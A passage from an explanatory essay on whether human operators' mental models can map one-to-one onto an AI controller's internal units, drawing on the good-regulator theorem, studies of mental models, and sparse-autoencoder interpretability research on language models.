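- The system may change, so that a model that used to be accurate no longer is. This would happen if someone reset the nine-state machine from steps of 3 to steps of 1.
- The reverse mapping may be ambiguous, as it is for "low".

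Moray thinks people probably keep a separate mental model for each kind of cause. One explanation for a rise in steam temperature in a nuclear plant might be that the operator turned the control clockwise, and another that the operator increased the neutron flux. Apprentices typically learn the first kind of explanation, while universities teach the second. If nobody teaches operators how the two fit together, theory may not help them find faults, which would explain the well-known disappointment with theoretical training.

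The evidence for the theory is thin. Lee and Moray (1989) reported only plans for experiments in *Experiments on a lattice theory of operator mental models*. According to the abstract of *New Methods for Modeling Human-Machine Interaction*, a 1996 symposium in which Moray took part, there was still little empirical evidence about the structure of the models people use.

The theory also concerns the operator's model of a plant, and an AI controller may have a different model of the same plant. The two models may not match even if both are exact homomorphisms of the plant. Suppose the plant is the nine-state machine with steps of 3. The operator groups its states into low, medium and high, while the controller groups them by their remainder after division by 3. Both groupings predict every transition in their own terms; in the controller's, a step of 3 leaves the remainder unchanged. But the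 low, medium and high groups each contain one state with each remainder, so the operator can't use the remainder to tell whether the level is low.

### The good-regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's paper does not show what its title claims, because its theorem is much weaker than its abstract. According to the abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". If that were so, a good tank controller would have the same structure as the tank, and so would an operator's good model of the tank, so we could expect the two to match. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

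In the theorem, the system produces an event $s$, the regulator responds with $r$, and together they determine an outcome $z$. The regulator may respond at random, with probabilities $p(r \mid s)$ that depend on the event. Conant and Ashby count it as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. By this measure, a controller that floods the room every day is as successful as one that never does.

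The proof begins with an optimal regulator that, for the same event, sometimes chooses a response leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to $z_2$. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy. This is impossible because an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy. All the responses it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random doesn't reduce entropy, so the simplest optimal regulator uses just one response per event. Its responses are then a function of the system's events, $h: S \to R$, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

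The proof does not show that $h$ is one-to-one. If keeping the inlet closed holds the tank's level constant, a valve welded shut is an optimal regulator, and $h$ maps every event to the same response. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though they would be needlessly complex.

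The theorem also concerns only the regulator's responses, not its internal states. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator sees only data about the system. If the data are good enough, the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then chosen a response, but it may not do so. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this notion of a model covers systems that don't use one. Thobani would also require predictions that represent the system's variables and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

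Wentworth proves a stronger result about internal states, under stricter conditions. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. It must decide optimally while storing as little as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that, for any two different sets of beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different decisions. What the regulator stores must then correspond one to one with the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states. This isomorphism relates the machine's memory to ideal probabilities, while an operator may think only of low, medium and high. The result also does not specify how the memory encodes the probabilities, so there need not be a separate unit for each one.

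*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer assumptions because it lets an observer supply the model. The observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together. If the agent can keep the pair within that set from some starting point, the observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how the paper accounts for simple simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. A welded valve has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes. Another observer may attribute different beliefs to the same agent. An operator can therefore interpret a successful controller as having beliefs without learning much about how it works.

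### The five premises

A direct mapping requires an isomorphism, and none of these theorems establishes one. The case for a direct mapping therefore depends on evidence about particular people and machines. The table lists the claim's five premises and the observations that would count for or against each.

| Premise | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator has one definite model | The operator uses the same concepts and makes the same predictions across different tasks, questions and days | The operator switches between incompatible models, or different ways of asking yield different models |
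| 2. Concepts and units match one to one | Each concept has exactly one unit, which responds when the concept applies and at no other time, and no units are left over | Several units share a concept, one unit serves several concepts, or a concept or unit has no partner |
| 3. The mapping preserves relations | Whenever one concept leads to another in the operator's model, the matching units behave the same way, even after someone changes one of them | The units match individually but lead to different results, as when "low stays low" fails from state 2 |
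| 4. The mapping is unique and stable | Independent searches find the same mapping, and it still holds on new inputs and after retraining | Two conflicting mappings fit equally well, or retraining breaks the mapping |
| 5. The mapping is what makes the system comprehensible | Operators predict new cases well when the mapping holds and poorly when it does not, with other conditions equal | Operators predict well without the mapping, or poorly with it |

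If "one-to-one" is weakened to a homomorphism from the machine's states to the operator's concepts, the first premise matters less. An operator can then have several models, as Moray proposed, provided each is definite enough to make predictions and has its own homomorphism.

The second premise fails as stated. The looser premise that replaces it requires every relevant machine state to fall under exactly one of the operator's concepts. Several states can then share a concept. Neurons can also be polysemantic, because the activations of a whole layer can determine whether the tank is nearly full even if no single neuron does.

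The third premise still holds, because a homomorphism must preserve relations, but it now covers only the relations in the operator's model. Causal abstraction applies the same idea to neural networks. It requires a simple algorithm to stay correct when someone changes a network's internal states.

Weakening the match does not make it unique. With steps of 3, the nine-state machine has at least two exact homomorphisms, one based on bands and one on remainders. Even an isomorphism may not be unique. An operator with nine concepts arranged in a ring could match them to the states of the step-of-1 machine in nine ways that preserve every transition. Identifying the right one would require some further fact, such as an alarm that sounds only in state 8. A weaker match is easier to keep stable, though, because the machine can change in ways that make no difference to the operator's concepts.

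The fifth premise is still false, because people predicted the toxicity ranking without any known match to the machine's internal states. An operator who knows about a homomorphism can still use it to predict what the machine will do, at the level of detail of the operator's own concepts. It helps less with repairs, because the operator may need to know exactly which low state the machine is in.

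## Whether an operator has one definite mental model

Researchers cannot list all of an operator's concepts the way anyone with access to the nine-state machine can list its states. They have to infer the concepts from what people say and do, and their results cast doubt on the premise that each operator has one definite model.

### Norman's calculator users

Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. All were fairly experienced with the machines, but most had also used several other calculators and mixed up the features. They would press the clear button several times before a new problem, although only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. One person balked at clearing the display in the middle of a problem because the button might also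 erase the stored numbers. Another avoided the memory for the same reason and wrote partial results on paper.

From this and similar work on devices ranging from text editors to aircraft, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, since people forget details they haven't used for a while. The models also lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. People have little ability to "run" their models, meaning to work out what a device will do next. They keep habits they themselves call superstitious, and they would rather press extra buttons than plan ahead. Norman thought the extra presses were sensible, because one rule then works on every calculator.

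The calculator has a definite state for each stored number, but a user who doesn't know which numbers the button clears has no definite belief to compare with those states. Norman also found that people's models include how sure they are of each part, and nothing in a calculator corresponds to "it probably cleared, but press again". His observations show what can be wrong with a mental model, but not how often professionals' models are wrong, because he gave no counts and calculator users have far less training than plant operators.

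### Several representations in one person

A well-trained operator may have several mental models rather than one. Moray thought operators keep a separate model for each kind of cause. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, makes the more general claim that people store two representations of the same information at once: a "verbatim" one that keeps the exact details, and a "gist" that keeps only what the information means to them. An operator who reads 87% on a level gauge would store both the number and something like "nearly full, keep an eye on it". The operator might forget the number within minutes but still remember to watch the tank. According to the theory, people rely more on gist as they gain experience.

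A controller might have a direction whose reading rises smoothly with the water level, which would match the number. It might also have a unit that switches on when the water is near the top, which would match the gist. If it has only one of these, it matches only one of the operator's two representations.

Old beliefs can also survive alongside new ones. Adults who know that plants are alive are still slower and less accurate at classifying an oak as alive than an owl. So an operator may use a different mental model when answering quickly than when given time to think.

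### How researchers elicit a mental model

Norman writes $t$ for the system, $M(t)$ for a person's mental model of it, and $C(M(t))$ for the scientist's account of that mental model. Any comparison between an operator and a machine has to use $C(M(t))$, because $M(t)$ cannot be observed directly. Sanchez and colleagues note that methods for eliciting mental models are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. The table applies five common elicitation methods to the tank.

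| Method | What the operator does | What the method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Talks while running the tank | Habits, and anything hard to put into words |
| Concept map | Draws "valve", "inflow" and "level" with labelled links | What happens when several links act at once |
| Card sorting | Arranges cards into groups or into an order | Relations that cut across the arrangement |
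| Relatedness ratings | Scores how closely "valve" and "alarm" are related | Whether one causes the other or both respond to the level |
| Prediction task | Says what will happen if the water pressure doubles | Why the operator expects it |

*Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams*, a study protocol from child welfare services, distinguishes open card sorts, in which people make up their own categories, from closed ones, in which the researcher supplies them. A closed sort can make an operator's mental model look more definite than it is, because an operator who has never considered whether "pump pressure" belongs under "inflow" or "safety" still has to choose one.

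Researchers can also infer different mental models for the same person depending on the method they use. One of Norman's participants always pressed the ENTER key twice and called it "just a superstition". A researcher who had only the keystrokes might conclude that this person thought ENTER needed two presses, but one who asked would learn that the person knew the second press was unnecessary. In the study of ranking algorithms by Popowski and colleagues, some people predicted the rankings well but gave the wrong reason for them. They would seem to have a good model if tested on their predictions and a bad one if interviewed.

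### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, worked. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

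People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found this illusion in experts as well as novices. An operator may therefore judge fairly accurately how well they know the shutdown procedure, but overestimate how well they understand why the controller shuts the valve.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. The ratings may also partly reflect general confidence. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand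 unrelated things, which would be odd if people inspected a separate stored model for each item. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, access to AI could worsen the problem because people may mistake what they could easily look up for their own knowledge.

According to *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003), people have skeletal frameworks of expectations that guide them as they build more detailed theories on the fly. If so, an operator who explains a controller partly builds their mental model while answering, and a different question might lead to a different model. Only the skeletal framework would then be stable enough to compare with a machine's representations.

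### Differences between people

People also differ from one another, even over common nouns. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. Participants saw each of 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so their concepts were fairly definite within one session. The experiment did not test whether they would answer the same way a month later.

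Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to cluster people who answered alike. The model was biased toward fewer clusters and allowed for the 12% of inconsistent answers. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The probability that two randomly chosen people had the same version was 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the word, and 13% to 33% for politicians.

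The participants were mostly unaware of this. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. Their guesses stayed around two-thirds for most questions, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features of either animals or politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. This experiment yielded 6 to 11 versions of each animal and 6 to 16 of each politician, which is close to the first result despite the different method.

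These numbers depend on what counts as a different concept. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful can still recognise the same animals as seals, and their disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful". Judgments of similarity also vary with which aspects a person compares. The paper's figure for average agreement between people, 50% with a range of 33% to 62% across concepts, is hard to interpret. On a choice between two options, random pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time, so 33% cannot be the share of pairs who gave the same answer. The clusters are better evidence of real differences.

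### Why one mapping cannot fit two different operators

Suppose operator A's concepts match the machine's units one to one through a mapping $f$, and operator B's concepts match the same units through a mapping $g$. Then it is possible to go from any of A's concepts to its unit, and from that unit back to one of B's concepts:

$$g^{-1} \circ f : A \to B$$

This combined mapping is also one-to-one, and it preserves relations if $f$ and $g$ do. So A and B must have the same number of concepts, related in the same way. If they don't, at least one of the two mappings fails.

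For example, operator A may think only of "safe" and "too high", while operator B thinks of "safe", "nearly full" and "overflowing". A controller with three units for the water level could match B's concepts but would have one unit too many for A. The match can also fail when both operators have the same number of concepts. If A calls the tank nearly full from 80% and B from 90%, a unit that switches on at 90% is right for B but late for A. The controller could have a separate unit for each threshold, but then each operator would have no concept for one of the units, which a strict one-to-one mapping rules out. A many-to-one mapping avoids this problem because each operator can group the machine's states differently.

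### Trained operators

Findings about finches and calculators may not apply to control-room operators. People who run the same equipment every day learn from the same manuals and diagrams, follow the same procedures and use the same names for things. Even if their private models differ, a standard model they have all learned might serve in place of those models.

Some evidence for this comes from *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024), a study of operators at SLAC, a laboratory in California, who adjust 27 parameters of a particle accelerator to make its X-ray beam brighter. The researchers used software to pick out 2,088 log entries about this task, written by 67 operators, from about 350,000 entries covering 14 years of operation. They then built separate networks for novices with less than a year of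 experience, people with one to four years, and experts. Two parameters had a stronger link the more often they appeared in the same entry.

The parameters fell into the same three groups at every level of experience: those that steer the beam, those that affect its energy and compression, and the rest. Only one or two parameters changed groups, although there are about $5.45 \times 10^{20}$ ways to divide 27 items. The links between parameters changed more. Links between groups averaged 0.27 times the strength of links within groups for novices, and 0.43 times for experts. The novices' strongest link joined two adjustments at the undulator, the row of magnets where the electrons emit X-rays. The experts' strongest link joined one of those adjustments to a compression setting over a mile away that affects how the beam enters the undulator.

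*Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) reports how cleanly the groups separate using modularity, which is near 0 for a division no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Modularity was 0.367 for novices, 0.349 for the middle level and 0.313 for experts. All three values are above 0.3, the usual threshold for a strong division, though the experts' only just.

The shared groups are less impressive than the number of possible divisions suggests. The software selected entries by their similarity to a training article that expert operators wrote, and experts guided what novices logged. The three levels contain 54, 54 and 26 people, a total of 134, but there were only 67 operators, so many people must appear at more than one level. Each network pools everyone at its level, so it can't show whether any two operators agree.

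If the networks do reflect mental models, operators keep the same broad categories as they learn but change how they connect the parameters. A mapping that preserved a novice's connections would stop matching the operator's mental model as the novice became an expert, even if the machine had not changed.

Operating theatres provide a more direct test of whether individuals agree. Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, recruited 20 teams of six, each with two people from surgery, two from anaesthesia and two from nursing. Before each of two simulated abdominal operations, everyone separately sorted 20 cards that named tasks. They put the tasks in order and chose which of the three subteams was primarily responsible for each. If two people gave a task ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$, their agreement on its position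 was

$$1 - \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{19}$$

Average agreement on the order was 87%, but two people who shuffled the cards at random would score about 65% on average. Agreement was lowest, at 57%, on when to tell the intensive care unit about a patient with a stab wound. Most surgeons put this at the start of the operation, while most other participants put it in the second half.

Agreement on responsibility averaged 70%, compared with 33% for random choices. Everyone agreed on who makes the incision. But agreement averaged only 51% for half of the tasks, and about 38% for checking the patient's position on the table, because all three subteams tended to choose themselves. People from the same subteam, who had shared training, agreed on 72–78% of responsibilities on average, only slightly more than the 69–72% for the whole team.

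Some of the disagreement may have arisen because participants had to name one subteam even if they thought the responsibility was shared. In *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams* (2023), Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues instead asked 106 staff at three Dutch hospitals to rank four professions from most to least responsible for each of 23 tasks. They agreed on tasks that were well defined or covered by a protocol, but their answers varied on the others. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and just 11 were surgeons, but the pattern fits the earlier study.

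Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) use the operating-room study as one of their cases in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. They depict a team's mental models as overlapping circles and note that every pair of members can share something even when the whole team shares nothing. They conclude that an explanation can be judged only for a stated audience, purpose and language. For example, a regression formula may explain a patient's risk of heart disease to someone with statistical training but be no use to the patient.

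The reply about trained operators is therefore right where a protocol or a course has settled the matter, but it shifts the claim from mental models to what Norman calls conceptual models, which teachers and designers construct to be accurate, consistent and complete. A wiring diagram or surgical checklist is a conceptual model. Unlike most mental models, it is definite, and it stays the same from one shift to the next. Engineers could compare a controller's internal states with the diagram without consulting the operators. But a match would show only that the machine corresponds to the diagram, and Norman found that people's mental models often differ from the conceptual model. Each operator would still need a test on new cases to show that they had learned the diagram, since they would probably overrate their own understanding of it.

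## Whether single machine features match single human concepts

A wiring diagram or a checklist can give a group of operators one agreed list of concepts. A direct mapping also assumes that these concepts match the machine's units one to one, but the evidence is mostly against this. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared units from three language models with about 2,100 human concepts, and a single unit was enough for only about 1% of them. Some units track a nameable concept closely, but the number found depends on how researchers divide up the network and which concepts they look for.

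### Why neurons fail as units

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would match one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. The activation space has only one dimension per neuron, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and each neuron contributes to several features.

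Suppose the tank controller has only two neurons but must track three things. It could represent them as three directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for "nearly full", (−0.5, 0.87) for "pump running" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "alarm on". The first neuron falls to −0.5 whether the pump runs or the alarm sounds, so an operator can't tell from its value alone which has happened. The table shows the reading along each direction in four situations.

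| What is going on | Activations | "Nearly full" reading | "Pump running" reading | "Alarm on" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly full | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nearly full, pump running | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, a network that ignores negative readings gets exactly the right answer. With two present, their readings drop to 0.5 but stay positive. With all three present, the directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none is present. The arrangement works only if the three rarely occur together, but an operator would want to detect a nearly full tank with the pump running and the alarm on.

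Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a measure of how far a feature has a dimension to itself, called its allocated capacity. For a feature with direction $\phi_i$ it is

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

In the example, each direction has length 1 and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. Each feature's capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, which matches three features sharing two dimensions equally. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and only then can a weighted sum of the activations read it without interference.

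Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, so these mixed responses don't prove superposition. Whatever their cause, mixed responses mean that a network can't be interpreted simply by matching each neuron to one concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

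If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this in five steps:

1. Researchers run a large body of text through the network and record the activations $h$ at one place in it.
2. An encoder computes a reading for every feature in its dictionary, $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$. In the basic version, $\sigma$ sets negative readings to zero.
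3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its reading and adds up the results, $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$ small. The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises large readings, which pushes most of them to zero.
5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label.

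Every direction in the decoder normally has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the readings and lengthening the directions to compensate, without reducing the number of active features.

An autoencoder that had found the three directions in the two-neuron controller would turn the activations (1, 0) into the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5, set the negative ones to zero, and rebuild (1, 0) from the "nearly full" feature alone. But training rewards accurate descriptions that use few features, whether or not those features match human concepts, and a person's concepts may not be the most compact way to describe a network's activations.

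The labels in step 5 are weak evidence that a feature matches a concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still produced plausible explanations of the autoencoders' features.

### Features that split, merge or go silent

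The researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and a different size gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. One known problem is that a feature can split into several in a larger autoencoder. For example, a small autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

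Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a new feature helped the smaller autoencoder reconstruct the activations more accurately, it carried information that the smaller autoencoder had been missing. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

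Larger dictionaries are more complete, but they also merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, and "blue" is split across three features instead of having its own. The penalty in step 4 is lower for the larger dictionary. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a reading of 1, they add 2 to the penalty, while a single feature halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a reading of 1.41.

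To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 features using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so these breakdowns are rough.

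People have concepts for both Einstein and scientists, so each dictionary contains some features that match human concepts well. But the researcher chooses which dictionary to use. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to pick a size that suits the task.

A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one does, a problem known as feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not respond to "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. This also lowers the penalty, because the specific feature's direction can include whatever the general one would have added. An operator who relied on a feature labelled "valve fault" might therefore miss a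 particular valve fault that has its own feature. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their autoencoders, but they note that the available test may not suit the part of the network they studied.

### Features that change between training runs

Training starts from random settings generated from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between its two directions passed 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

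For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features had a match in the second run. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label accurately predicted where it would respond. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An operator with only the second dictionary would have no feature for a concept that the first dictionary contained.

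Features overlapped more between runs with smaller dictionaries, longer training or an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Few features were near that average, because many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

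Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the rebuilt activations damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those were active less often. Labels for unstable features more often described surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

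Although the unstable features differed individually from run to run, together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time. Some of the disagreement between runs may be like that between two surveyors who describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east, but agree about where everything is. If so, the network does contain the information, but there is no fact about which directions are its units.

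These results make stable features the better candidates for a match with human concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most, and used them to build a dictionary that was more stable and about as accurate. This reduces chance differences between runs, but researchers still have to choose a dictionary size.

### Representational atoms

Hu and colleagues defined what a basic unit should be before looking for one. Their "representational atoms" are directions that stay distinguishable from one another, and each activation is a sum of a few of them. The researchers score any proposed set of units on two criteria.

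The first is fidelity, which measures how accurately the units rebuild the activations. A score of 1 is perfect.

The second is stability. The name is unlucky, because it has nothing to do with agreement between training runs. It measures whether different combinations of atoms could produce the same activations. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two atoms and at most $K$ atoms are active at once, Hu and colleagues prove that only one combination is possible whenever

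$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

In the two-neuron controller, the directions overlap by 0.5, measured by cosine similarity. That is below the limit of 1 for $K = 1$ but above the limit of 1/3 for $K = 2$. The activations (0.5, 0.87) can be either the sum of "nearly full" and "pump running" or "alarm on" multiplied by −1, so if negative amounts are allowed, nobody can tell which combination is present. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an adjusted cosine that corrects for a general tilt in the activations, but the idea is the same.

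The condition quickly becomes strict as more atoms are active at once. With 50 active, no two atoms may overlap by more than about 0.01. Hu and colleagues therefore don't require every pair to meet it. They set $\mu$ to the overlap that a share $q$ of pairs stay within, and $K$ to the number of active atoms that a share $q$ of inputs stay within. Their score is the largest $q$ for which the condition still holds. A high score is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. One of their dictionaries scores 99.82%, but it has about 147,000 atoms and therefore nearly 11 billion pairs. The remaining 0.18% is about 20 million pairs that may overlap too much.

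By these criteria, neurons have high fidelity and low stability. Features from widely used public autoencoders are more stable but lose information. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per input, stability trades off directly against fidelity. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, reducing that number from 50 to 20 raised stability from 39% to 85% but lowered fidelity from 89% to 80%.

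Hu and colleagues' own autoencoder has two learned thresholds for each atom and keeps only readings above the upper one or below the lower one. They tested it on four language models and two image generators. Its stability was above 98% on all six models, and its fidelity was above 95% on all of them except Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older image generator, where it was 85.5%. They also prove that an autoencoder of this type can recover the atoms exactly. But they assume that suitable atoms exist and put them into the autoencoder by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training will find them.

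More stable units also tended to have clearer meanings. Hu and colleagues sampled ten units from each autoencoder at each place they studied. For each unit, they judged what share of the inputs that activated it had something specific in common. Across 40 combinations of model, data and autoencoder, the rank correlation between this share and stability was 0.71.

### Atoms compared with human concepts

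A unit with a clear meaning may cover only part of a human concept. Hu and colleagues tested this with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe word meanings using 2,540 basic elements called sememes, such as "morning" or "bacteria". They kept the 2,135 sememes that applied to at least two of the roughly 123,000 English entries. They passed the entries through Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and trained a separate autoencoder on every layer.

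Each sememe then corresponds to a set of entries, namely those the experts tagged with it. Each atom also corresponds to a set, the entries that activate it. Precision is the share of the atom's entries that belong to the sememe, and recall is the share of the sememe's entries that the atom covers. The match score, F1, is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

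For each sememe, Hu and colleagues searched all layers for the atom with the highest F1. They then built a combination of atoms, starting with none and repeatedly adding whichever one raised F1 most. They counted an entry as covered if any atom in the combination responded to it, and stopped when no atom raised F1 further or the combination had 800 atoms. The table gives averages over all sememes.

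| Model | Precision of best atom | Recall of best atom | F1 of best atom | F1 of combination | Atoms in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

About two-thirds of the entries that activate the best atom belong to the sememe, but these are only about a quarter of the sememe's entries, so the typical atom is narrower than the human concept. Most sememes needed more than six atoms, usually from different layers, and sememes with more entries needed more. "Malawi", which has eight entries, needed two atoms in Gemma-2-2B, while "morning", which has 113, needed 40. Those 40 atoms picked out all 113 entries and 20 others, including "sunset", though Hu and colleagues judged that seven of the 20 did belong under "morning".

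The most reliable part of this result is that single atoms matched sememes poorly. For Gemma-2-2B, the search kept the best match for each sememe from up to 3.8 million atoms. Searching that many atoms makes high scores by chance more likely, but the average was still only 0.31.

The success of the combinations is harder to judge. The search considered only atoms for which at least half the entries belonged to the sememe. Suppose it found, for each entry in a set, an atom that responded to that entry and to one entry outside the set. The combination would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, even if no atom was related to the concept. Hu and colleagues checked that F1 was no higher when atoms came from a wider range of layers, but this doesn't address the problem. A better control would be to run the same search on random groups of entries.

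The number of atoms per concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. Each autoencoder had between 143,000 and 147,000 atoms and trained on about 123,000 entries, so it had enough atoms for one per entry. Since features split as a dictionary grows, a concept might well take fewer than 54 to 62 atoms in a smaller dictionary.

HowNet is an imperfect stand-in for human concepts. Its experts tagged "tuxedo" with "day" and "cockneyfy" with "capital". These tags may make sense as parts of a definition, but few people would call a tuxedo a kind of day. An atom that tracked capital cities perfectly would score lower because it didn't respond to "cockneyfy". HowNet also has a single set of concepts for everyone, whereas Marti and colleagues found that people hold many different versions of even common animal concepts. Each entry either has a tag or lacks it, so the comparison can't represent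 gradual changes, such as a tank getting fuller.

Some of these faults make single atoms look worse than they are, so the true share of one-to-one matches could be higher than 1%. It would have to be far higher for the second premise to hold, because that premise requires a match for every concept.

### Features that do match a concept

Some features come close to matching a single human concept. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, two separate runs on Pythia both found a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often". The two features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the labels predicted almost perfectly where each feature would respond.

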